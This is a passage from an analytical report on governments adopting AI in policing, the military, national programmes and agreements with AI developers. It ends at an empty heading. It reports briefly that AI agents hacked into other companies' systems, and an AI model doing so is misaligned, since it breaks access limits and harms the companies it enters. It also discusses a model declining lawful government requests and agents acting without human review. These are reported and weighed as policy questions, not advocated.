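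However, police often don't need advanced AI. If they have a photograph of a suspect, face recognition can search for him more cheaply and predictably than a general-purpose model can. The British vans only have to match faces against a list that officers chose in advance. Advanced AI helps more when police don't yet know whom they are looking for, or when they have far more text than they can read. These conditions fit intelligence work and immigration enforcement better than ordinary policing.

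Many governments struggle to make even the older tools work. Lahore, in Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. In the Philippines, people Feldstein consulted described Chinese surveillance equipment as largely "security theater". He blames systems that can't exchange data and a lack of expertise, among other things. A language model can help with messy records, but not with a database that another ministry refuses to share.

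Better analysis may also achieve little if nobody acts on it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, worry that very capable AI could give states unprecedented powers of surveillance. But they also describe a tax department that used a model to identify fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist, but the department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. Similarly, a police force with 200 officers can't visit all 5,940 people on the model's shortened list in the smuggling example.

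Courts and suppliers can also refuse, though neither is a reliable check. Judges can throw out evidence or order an agency to release someone, but agencies sometimes violate court orders. In January 2026, a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. Anthropic has refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance, but an agency can often switch to a competitor or an open-weight model.

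Police also have little need for AI that acts alone. An officer still has to make the arrest, and a system that finds the suspect and drafts the warrant provides most of the benefit without having any formal authority. Advanced AI will therefore probably come early to well-funded national agencies that have already linked their data. It will probably have very broad access to personal information but be allowed only to inform or recommend.

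A model can have considerable influence even if it only sorts information for officers. When a model sorts ICE's tips, officers make every decision about the tips they read, but they may never see the ones it ranks lowest. Reading a random sample of the low-ranked tips, as a benefits agency can do with claims, would reveal some that the model ranked too low, but an agency under pressure to make more arrests may not want to spend the time.

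## Armed forces and intelligence agencies

Armed forces, like immigration police, collect far more material than their analysts can read. They also fear that an enemy will adopt AI first. In some jobs, such as defending a computer network, a person may be too slow to approve every step. The United States publishes more about its military use of AI than its main rivals do. Its military usually starts by using a general-purpose model for unclassified office work. It may then use the model on classified networks, then for planning and intelligence, and finally to run agents that can act. By late 2026 the Pentagon was using AI extensively for office work but had only begun to let agents act.

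### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil. This portal gives more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three have cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data.

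The number of users grew quickly. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million in June, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July. In September the portal had more than 2 million users in one week, according to a Pentagon official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). That is up to two thirds of the people who can use it. The earlier figures may include people who logged in once and never came back, so the three figures aren't directly comparable.

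As with civilian chatbots, these counts don't measure how deeply the military uses AI. The Pentagon expects ChatGPT to help mostly with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Some units have gone further. MeriTalk reported that Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the department's GenAI Task Force, said his team worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to build an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The figure is the team's own and doesn't show how often someone had to correct the agent's work.

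### Access to classified networks

Impact Level 5 doesn't cover classified data, so a supplier needs further approvals before its model can handle it. Anthropic's approval process is unusually well documented because the company sued the Pentagon. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

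The computer systems also need their own authorisation, such as Impact Level 6 for data up to Secret. A developer can save time by working through a contractor whose systems are already authorised. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude would run in Palantir's Impact Level 6 environment. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partners' platforms.

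Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model on prompts that resemble real work before they approve it for operations. Anthropic can't change a model after the Pentagon has installed it, so the Pentagon has to replace the whole model to change it, and it can test the replacement first. Civilian agencies had a weaker check when OpenAI made more capable models available inside the agencies' existing ChatGPT service.

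This isolation, however, also prevents Anthropic from seeing the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov's monitoring software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't stop anything. If officers misuse the model, only the government can notice.

Approving a system for one kind of data may not be enough either, because AI can infer secrets from less sensitive records. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, gave MeriTalk's audience a hypothetical example. A model with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans could work out which units will be least ready to fight in the next 60 days, even if no single document contains that assessment.

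### Maven, planning and intelligence

The Maven Smart System is the best-known American system for military planning and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Palantir is now the main contractor. The system puts information from satellites, drones and other sensors on a shared map, and helps staff turn a detection into a proposed target. Much of this is image recognition, not advanced AI. A language model can also summarize written reports, answer questions about what is on the map, and draft plans.

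Maven mostly makes recommendations, because officers remain responsible for approving strikes. But outsiders can't see how closely those officers check its proposals or how often they reject them, so it's hard to know how effective a safeguard their approval is. Hetrick's task force builds tools on both Maven and GenAI.mil, which suggests that software for office work and software for operations are converging.

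A planning model needs records that many commands hold. Officials told a conference that the Pentagon's data work covers 800 sources, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Armed forces can gather records more easily than most institutions because leaders can order units to share them. Andrew Mapes, deputy head of the department's AI office, described such sharing as "the expectation from the top". But leaders can't clean up the records just by ordering units to share them. The Defense Logistics Agency, which handles about 13 billion transactions, is still trying to standardise practices across the agency.

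Intelligence agencies are even harder to assess. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked a small AI company to map fentanyl distribution networks from open sources. Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution* repeats a claim that the company's systems found 100% more companies and 400% more people engaged in illicit activity than older methods did. Those figures count suspects, some of whom may have been innocent. The article also predicted that AI would reach virtually every part of intelligence work by the end of 2025, which nobody outside the agencies can check.

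The military began using Claude in connection with various operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the 2026 war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Neither account describes what the models did. Support could mean summarising intercepted messages or proposing targets, which carry very different levels of authority.

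GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project once it was in use. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is hard to add later if nobody has planned for it.

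### Agents on Army networks

In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, which trains AI agents for jobs such as data engineering and network analysis. The agents first worked in an isolated test environment, and the task force has since let them work inside the Army's part of the military network. Human operators check what an agent has done and retrain it before moving on to the next task.

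The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, compares each agent to a new recruit who can do only basic work. He wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", according to The Vanguard USA, which drew on reporting by DefenseScoop. He also said that, so far, none of the agents had strayed. That is reassuring, but he is in charge of the project. To judge his claim, outsiders would need to know what the agents had tried to do and how the Army would detect a violation.

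A second Army programme, Project Griffin, shows why commanders might want agents to act alone. It aims to respond to attacks without waiting for an operator. If the Army's network came under 1,000 automated attacks in an hour, and an operator needed three minutes to check each proposed response, it would take 50 operators working the full hour to check them all. If agents handled the simple cases alone and passed on 5%, three operators would be enough.

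Errors could spread just as quickly. An Army official said the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity about 90% of the time. At that rate, it would miss 100 attacks in the example. The figure doesn't measure how often the platform flags harmless activity. An agent that cuts off a server after a false alarm could shut down a supply system.

The Army is still deciding which responses its AI agents may carry out. The approval process for weapons is more formal. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, so an AI agent could start acting alone on a network without that review.

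### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

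On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March.

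The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and commanders should decide how to use a military tool within the law, and that they can't make plans that depend on one that may refuse. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had declined some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander under attack could reasonably find that unacceptable. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline to do business with the government, but that its control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

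Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare. It also said that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so limiting Claude to "lawful" uses wasn't enough. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The company couldn't watch how officers used Claude or enforce its contract through the software, although it could train Claude to refuse some requests.

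Both sides had a decent case about the contract. The harder question was whether the government could do more than switch suppliers. Hegseth had used two laws to do so, and courts reached opposite results on them.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
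| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Does the company need bad motives? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic's public criticism? | Yes | No, it responded to failed contract talks |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models. She also pointed to an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. This is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage.

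The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but wrote that it manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate". The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send its employees into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk.

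The dispute was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

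On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms prohibit weapons development, but RedState reports that the company permits it. Anthropic continued to sell to civilian agencies.

Anthropic's refusal doesn't seem to have kept the military from using AI, because other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms. But it showed how hard it can be to remove a model from military systems. The Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable risk, yet gave its units 180 days to remove it and reportedly kept using it in a war.

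### Chinese military adoption

The argument that the United States must hurry depends largely on what China is doing, and there is far less public evidence about that. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at the Chinese military's main research academy, had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool designed for military questions and intelligence work. In 2025 Reuters found Chinese military procurement notices that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

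This evidence shows that Chinese military researchers and buyers want to use language models. It doesn't show how many units have the models, how well the models work or what authority the models have. China has no public equivalent of GenAI.mil's user counts, GAO's survey or the court record in Anthropic's case.

The public evidence is too thin to tell whether the American or Chinese military has adopted advanced AI faster or more deeply. China has capable domestic models, and its military may be much further along in using them than outsiders can see. It may also have the same trouble as the Pentagon with unreliable models and inconsistent records. American officials have classified intelligence that may settle the question, but they also have a reason to emphasise the threat from China when they ask for money or fewer restrictions.

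### Rivalry, money and secrecy

A country that is unsure about a rival can feel pushed to adopt AI, because its officials may assume the worst. Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to calls for slower AI development. This argument is strongest for network defence, where a defender who waits for approval may lose to an attacker who doesn't. It is weaker for planning, because an army helps its enemy if it relies on a bridge that a model made up, and the enemy will also try to deceive the model.

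Armed forces can also pay more. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, a month before the company offered Claude to civilian agencies for $1. But funding to build AI systems doesn't guarantee enough staff to check them. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring.

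Secrecy leaves fewer outsiders able to object, but classified work also needs cleared staff, separate networks and more approvals, which delay adoption without necessarily stopping it. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon join GenAI.mil, but it arrived almost nine months later, "after months of security testing", as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). After approving it, the Pentagon could offer ChatGPT to more than 3 million people at once.

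Command responsibility probably does more to slow adoption. Commanders answer for what their units do, so they have good reason not to hand important decisions to a tool that fails unpredictably. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Military Times that troops will have to recognise when it is inappropriate to hand a decision to a machine. Soldiers can also refuse unlawful orders. AI agents that obeyed whoever controlled them would remove this check on a small group trying to seize power.

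Commanders may also distrust AI. Eubank has asked whether "we as humans" are ready to let agents act. The dispute over Claude suggests that people can distrust a model for different reasons. Pentagon officials worried that it would refuse a lawful order, while Anthropic worried that it would carry out a lethal task badly. More training might make a model more likely to follow lawful orders and better at lethal tasks, but commanders couldn't necessarily trust a model just because it never refused.

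AI seems likely to enter armed forces early and deeply, but mainly in particular jobs. Agents are most likely to act alone in network defence, because attacks arrive quickly and people can undo many of the responses. Intelligence work may give AI the broadest access to secrets while formally limiting it to recommendations. Decisions to kill will probably require official human approval for longer, but if AI proposed targets faster, the person approving them would have less time to judge each one.

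Eubank's plan to loosen restrictions in steps is more careful than giving agents wide permissions at the start, but an agent's success on easy tasks is poor evidence of how it will handle rare and dangerous ones. The Army would reduce that risk if it tested agents on simulated emergencies before each step and decided beforehand which failures would make it tighten the restrictions again.

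## National programmes ordered from the top

A defence secretary can order the armed forces to adopt AI, and a head of government can try to do the same with every ministry at once. The leader announces a target and a deadline and makes a central office responsible for meeting them. That office chooses a shared platform or a supplier, tells ministries to connect their services to it, and collects reports on their progress. Such an order can settle disputes that would delay a single agency, such as who pays and whether one department has to share its records with another. But it can't make a poor product work, and ministries may put more effort into reporting progress than achieving it. A leader may therefore announce far more uses of AI than ministries have tested in temporary pilots with a limited group or put into daily use on real cases.

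### China's AI Plus policy

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), sent its "AI Plus" order to every province and ministry in August 2025. The order's best-known targets are for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets cover the whole economy, and the devices include cars, phones and household appliances. The order gives no method for calculating the rate, so China could perhaps meet the targets mostly by selling AI phones. The State Council also wants AI to play a significantly larger role in public governance by 2027, but it sets no number for this.

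The wording on government is also fairly cautious. Ministries should introduce AI into government affairs in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion", but "accelerate" its use in public tenders. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates the policy, and each region adapts it to local conditions.

Ministries then write their own plans. The education ministry's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the State Council's order as part of its basis. The industrial plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". Officials can count companies much more easily than they can measure whether AI has improved a factory.

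Local governments in China had already started adopting AI. In February 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model, the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "AI digital employees" for work such as checking documents and routing residents' requests. The district said they cut document review time by 90%, but nobody outside the district seems to have checked that figure. Each one has a human "guardian" who is responsible for its work. Other cities announced similar systems within days. They could move quickly because using an open-weight model doesn't require a deal with its developer.

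Some of the adoption that the national order called for had taken place about six months before it was issued. Local systems were already in use, mostly to inform staff and draft for them, and Beijing mainly endorsed them and pressed other places to follow. In guidelines issued in October 2025, the NDRC and China's internet regulator treated models as aids to officials and warned local governments against wasteful duplicate projects. The warning suggests that some of them had bought AI mainly for appearances.

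### Agents across the Emirati government

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has set a more demanding target, which is for AI agents to deliver half of government services within two years. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced the target on 23 April 2026, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). He wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", which sounds like a system that acts alone. Ministries would be judged partly on how quickly they adopted AI.

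The two offices at the centre of the programme then set themselves higher targets. The Presidential Court wants agents to support 75% of its services, and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs wants to convert 75% of its operations. Both also launched prizes for their three best agents, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. The ministry plans to assess its readiness first, then move through training and pilots to a full rollout.

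Officials have mostly been preparing. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* describes a retreat where the government presented early agents to more than 400 ministers and senior officials. In August, over 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents for strategy and policy. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports the workshop as the "operational start" of that part of the project.

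On 25 November, seven months into the two years, the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI. Two days later the government named the platform's first 17 partners, a mix of Emirati and foreign organisations, as Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap*. Ministries will develop and run their agents on FedAI and reach AI models through a single gateway. This should make security easier to manage and let ministries reuse each other's tools, but whoever runs the gateway could also cut off or change the models behind many services at once.

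The public will use the programme through Mira, an assistant due in March 2027. According to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026), Mira will start with work permits, passports, health care and education. If it can complete a renewal rather than just direct people to the right form, it would go well beyond the chatbots most governments use. By late 2026 the UAE had announced a very large programme and shown some pilots, but hadn't opened its main public service.

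### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, though it had few duties at the time. He promised that it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. The presidential decree behind the appointment put Rama in charge of creating and operating the virtual minister, so a human politician is still legally responsible for it.

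The software is much more ordinary. Diella began in January 2025 as a text chatbot on eAlbania, the government's website for public services, where it directed people to the service they needed. A later version added a voice and an animated woman in traditional dress. The National Agency for Information Society built it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models. By mid-2025 people had obtained more than 36,000 documents with Diella's help, but the website's existing software generated them.

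Diella already provides information, but its role in making decisions has only been announced. The government plans to transfer procurement work to it gradually. This work includes deciding what to buy, writing the specification, checking which companies are eligible, scoring the bids and hearing complaints. An AI system might score bids more consistently than an official whose cousin owns one of the bidding companies. But if that official writes a specification that only the cousin's company can meet, scoring the bids fairly won't prevent the favouritism.

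The people who manage the system could also interfere with it. In December 2025 a court put the head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging. The allegations concerned the agency's contracts, not Diella's advice, but they weaken the argument that software takes decisions away from people who might be corrupt.

Opposition politicians protested when Rama played a video of Diella addressing parliament, and one called it a "propaganda fantasy". In October 2025 Rama announced 83 more assistants, for his party's members of parliament. Announcing these assistants, like announcing Diella's title, is easier than building an agent that can safely award a contract.

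### DOGE and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's administration has used executive orders, guidance and central purchasing to bring AI into the US government, but it hasn't set a target for the share of government work that AI should do. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions, some of them on government adoption, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The paper stresses that its comparison of such policies covers them as written, not whether anyone carried them out.

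In the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) tried to bring AI into agencies largely by command. President Trump created it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Elon Musk led it informally. Its staff went into agencies to cut spending and used AI to help find what to cut. One official told *The Washington Post* that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines".

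DOGE's best-documented tool shows how haste can lead to errors. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to find contracts that could be cancelled at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals. The model read only the first few pages of each contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. Officials still chose which contracts to cancel, but they started from the tool's list.

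DOGE also built a tool to help eliminate about half of a catalogue of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI in Government*, found that DOGE had automated few tasks successfully and saved little money. By November 2025 Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief, was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. The president's backing had got DOGE's staff and tools into agencies very fast, but this produced little lasting automation.

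Schneier and Sanders had warned in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) that if such a project succeeded and AI agents did civil servants' jobs, a leader could redirect a welfare programme or an immigration agency by changing one instruction. At present, a new president's orders have little effect until thousands of civil servants change what they do, and many of them outlast the president. Schneier and Sanders accept that replacing them with AI could help an elected government carry out its promises, but it would help an authoritarian one just as much.

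Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, and so far its job differs from DOGE's. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks, civil liberties and the costs of regulation, among other subjects, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting it commissioned a study of risks and set up committees on incident reporting, infrastructure and law enforcement, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported. Clayton said in an interview that he wants people to see the government as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

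None of this orders an agency to use AI. However, the force's reported vice-chairs include Kupor and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who both have a lot of influence over how the government adopts AI. The force could become a central office for AI adoption if Trump asked it to.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed five days before Trump created the force, also concerns the companies more than the agencies. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed on four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method. The accord is voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the heads of Microsoft and Palantir,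 whose software agencies use a great deal, among those who attended but didn't sign.

### Targets and token compliance

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. An agency can comply by editing its documents without changing any systems. Critics of top-down programmes expect ambitious adoption targets to produce similarly superficial compliance, especially when officials' careers depend on meeting them.

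The UAE has set several targets, which makes them a useful test. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge Agent 'Mira'* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, gives the government's version of them.

| Target | What a ministry could interpret in its own favour |
|---|---|
| Models "supported by" AI agents across 50% of operations, services and procedures | How much the agent has to do, and whether to count services or cases |
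| At least 50% less time to carry out operations and develop strategies | Which starting time to compare with, and whether waiting counts |
| 90% better quality and accuracy | What "better" means (a process that is already 90% accurate can't become 90% more accurate, so this may mean fewer errors) |
| Training for 80,000 federal employees | What an employee can do after the course |

The first target has also become weaker. In April, it required agents to deliver half of all services, but by November they only had to support them. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, said 50% is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists. He thinks trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

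A ministry's progress can look very different depending on whether it counts services or cases. A hypothetical ministry offers 100 services and handles a million cases a year. Ten busy services, such as permit renewals, account for 800,000 cases, while fifty obscure certificates account for 50,000. Giving AI agents the certificates would cover 50% of services and 5% of cases, while giving them the ten busy services would cover 10% of services and 80% of cases. The second choice would change far more people's dealings with the state, but a ministry that reports the number of services covered would get a higher figure from the first.

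Even a ministry that takes its target seriously might hand over cases before its AI agents are ready, or halve its processing time mainly by cutting human review. A central office could catch both problems by asking how many cases agents finished without staff, how often reviewers or appeals reversed the result, and how long people waited in total. It would also need to publish the answers, because an office that judges ministries by their speed has a reason to accept flattering figures.

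But orders can have lasting benefits even if the headline number means little. The Cabinet has given ministries a shared platform and added rules on buying AI to its financial policies. A ministry that begins with fifty unimportant certificates will still have connected its systems to FedAI, which should make the next fifty services easier to add.

### Do small, centralised states move first?

There are good reasons to expect a country like the UAE to lead in national AI programmes. It has few ministries, plenty of money and a digital identity system that residents already use. Its leaders can overrule a reluctant department, and there are no opposition parties or trade unions to oppose them. A democracy of 300 million people would struggle to agree on one AI assistant for passports, and even more on one for all government services.

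So far, a country's size and central control don't seem to matter much to how quickly it can give government staff a chatbot, because the product already exists and almost anyone can buy or download it. In the United States, agencies gave chatbots to millions of staff within about a year without a national target. Chinese districts put DeepSeek to work within weeks of its release. The UAE will take eleven months to get from the April announcement to Mira's launch, if Mira launches on time. Albania is also small, but its AI minister still mostly answers questions.

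Small centralised states have more of an advantage in the next step, letting agents act across departments, because it takes shared records and someone with the power to change how several ministries work. But Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that redesigning workflows and policies is the hardest part and takes a federal government several years. An order from the top can start that work sooner, but somebody still has to go through each procedure.

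The lack of opposition could let the UAE give agents real authority early, but it might also make the government slow to learn about their mistakes. Nearly nine in ten people in the UAE are foreign nationals, and work permits are among Mira's first tasks. A worker whose permit an agent wrongly refuses could lose the right to stay, and has no vote and little leverage to complain.

### Agreements with AI developers

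Many governments deal directly with the companies that build the models. Through OpenAI for Countries, a programme started in May 2025, OpenAI offers to help governments build data centres and provide citizens with a local version of ChatGPT. In return, it asks partner countries to invest in its wider infrastructure. The UAE was the first to join, with a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi and OpenAI have since announced a project to make the emirate's government rules readable by AI. Whoever translates the rules will have to decide what they mean, as the designers of the Dutch student grants system did.

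Britain has signed looser agreements, including memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The OpenAI memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. Under it, the two sides will explore uses of AI in public services, possible investment in infrastructure, and ways to share technical information about security. After a minister signs such a document, a department still needs a contract, a budget, approval to use personal data, and staff who want the tool before it can adopt one. In January 2026, almost a year after signing its memorandum, Anthropic announced that it would help build and pilot an assistant for jobseekers on the government's website.

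These agreements can help a government learn about coming developments in AI and test models before they reach the public. They also give a few companies regular access to ministers and early knowledge of what departments want, well before bidding for contracts begins. Even a non-binding memorandum can make one supplier the obvious choice. Open bidding on later contracts and publishing what each side has shared would reduce this risk.

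### State control of frontier development

In all of these agreements the companies keep control of their models. A government could go further and help run frontier development, or take it over. It might start by testing models before release, then require tighter security and vetted staff, put its own officials inside the company, buy shares, and finally merge the leading developers into one state project. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke (2024) call the middle of this range "soft nationalization", where the state gains control piece by piece and the companies remain private.

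The US government has taken some of the early steps. In June 2026 Trump ordered a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and officials finished it by August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Its measures could later become law. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, combines government laboratories, data and computers with companies' models for scientific research. The Pentagon also claimed the power to make a developer supply its model on the state's terms when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

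The best-known prediction of a full state project is in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that the US government would be involved in some form of project by 2027 or 2028, because no state would leave such a powerful military technology to start-ups with weak security. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Events in 2026 have strengthened the argument about security. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times. The FBI also charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a room where executives discussed research and product plans.

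One argument against a government takeover is that AI development, unlike the atomic bomb, doesn't need state funding. Private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Researchers could also resign if the government took over, and the loss of skill might outweigh the gain in security. The government can get most of what it wants through contracts, as the Pentagon did when other suppliers accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. Trump also says that regulation shouldn't stifle AI, so it would be odd for him to order a takeover.

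Other objections are that a state project would be unwise. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an open bid for dominance would invite rivals to sabotage it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024) worry that a single project would give too much power to whoever controlled it. These are good reasons to avoid such a project, but weaker evidence about what governments will do, since a frightened government may ignore them.

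Private companies such as DeepSeek build many of China's leading models, but the State Council wants the Communist Party to lead the AI Plus initiative throughout and more long-term state capital to go into AI. Beijing may be able to direct its developers without owning them. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments that put the best Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models in mid-2026. If that gap closed, more people in Washington would probably call for a state project.

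Over the next few years, governments look much more likely to tighten supervision of private developers than to take ownership of them. A full takeover would probably require a war, a disaster caused by AI or strong evidence that a rival was about to pull ahead. It could then happen quickly, because some of the legal powers already exist and governments would already have staff inside the companies and contracts with them.

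## Private institutions and the AI developers themselves

A government that took over an AI company today would find AI agents already doing much of the work there. Developers use their models on their own code and experiments before anyone else can, and they have delegated more work to them than any government office is publicly known to have delegated to AI. Ordinary businesses have delegated far less, but some of them run payment systems or power grids, or do work for the state.

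### Why developers go first

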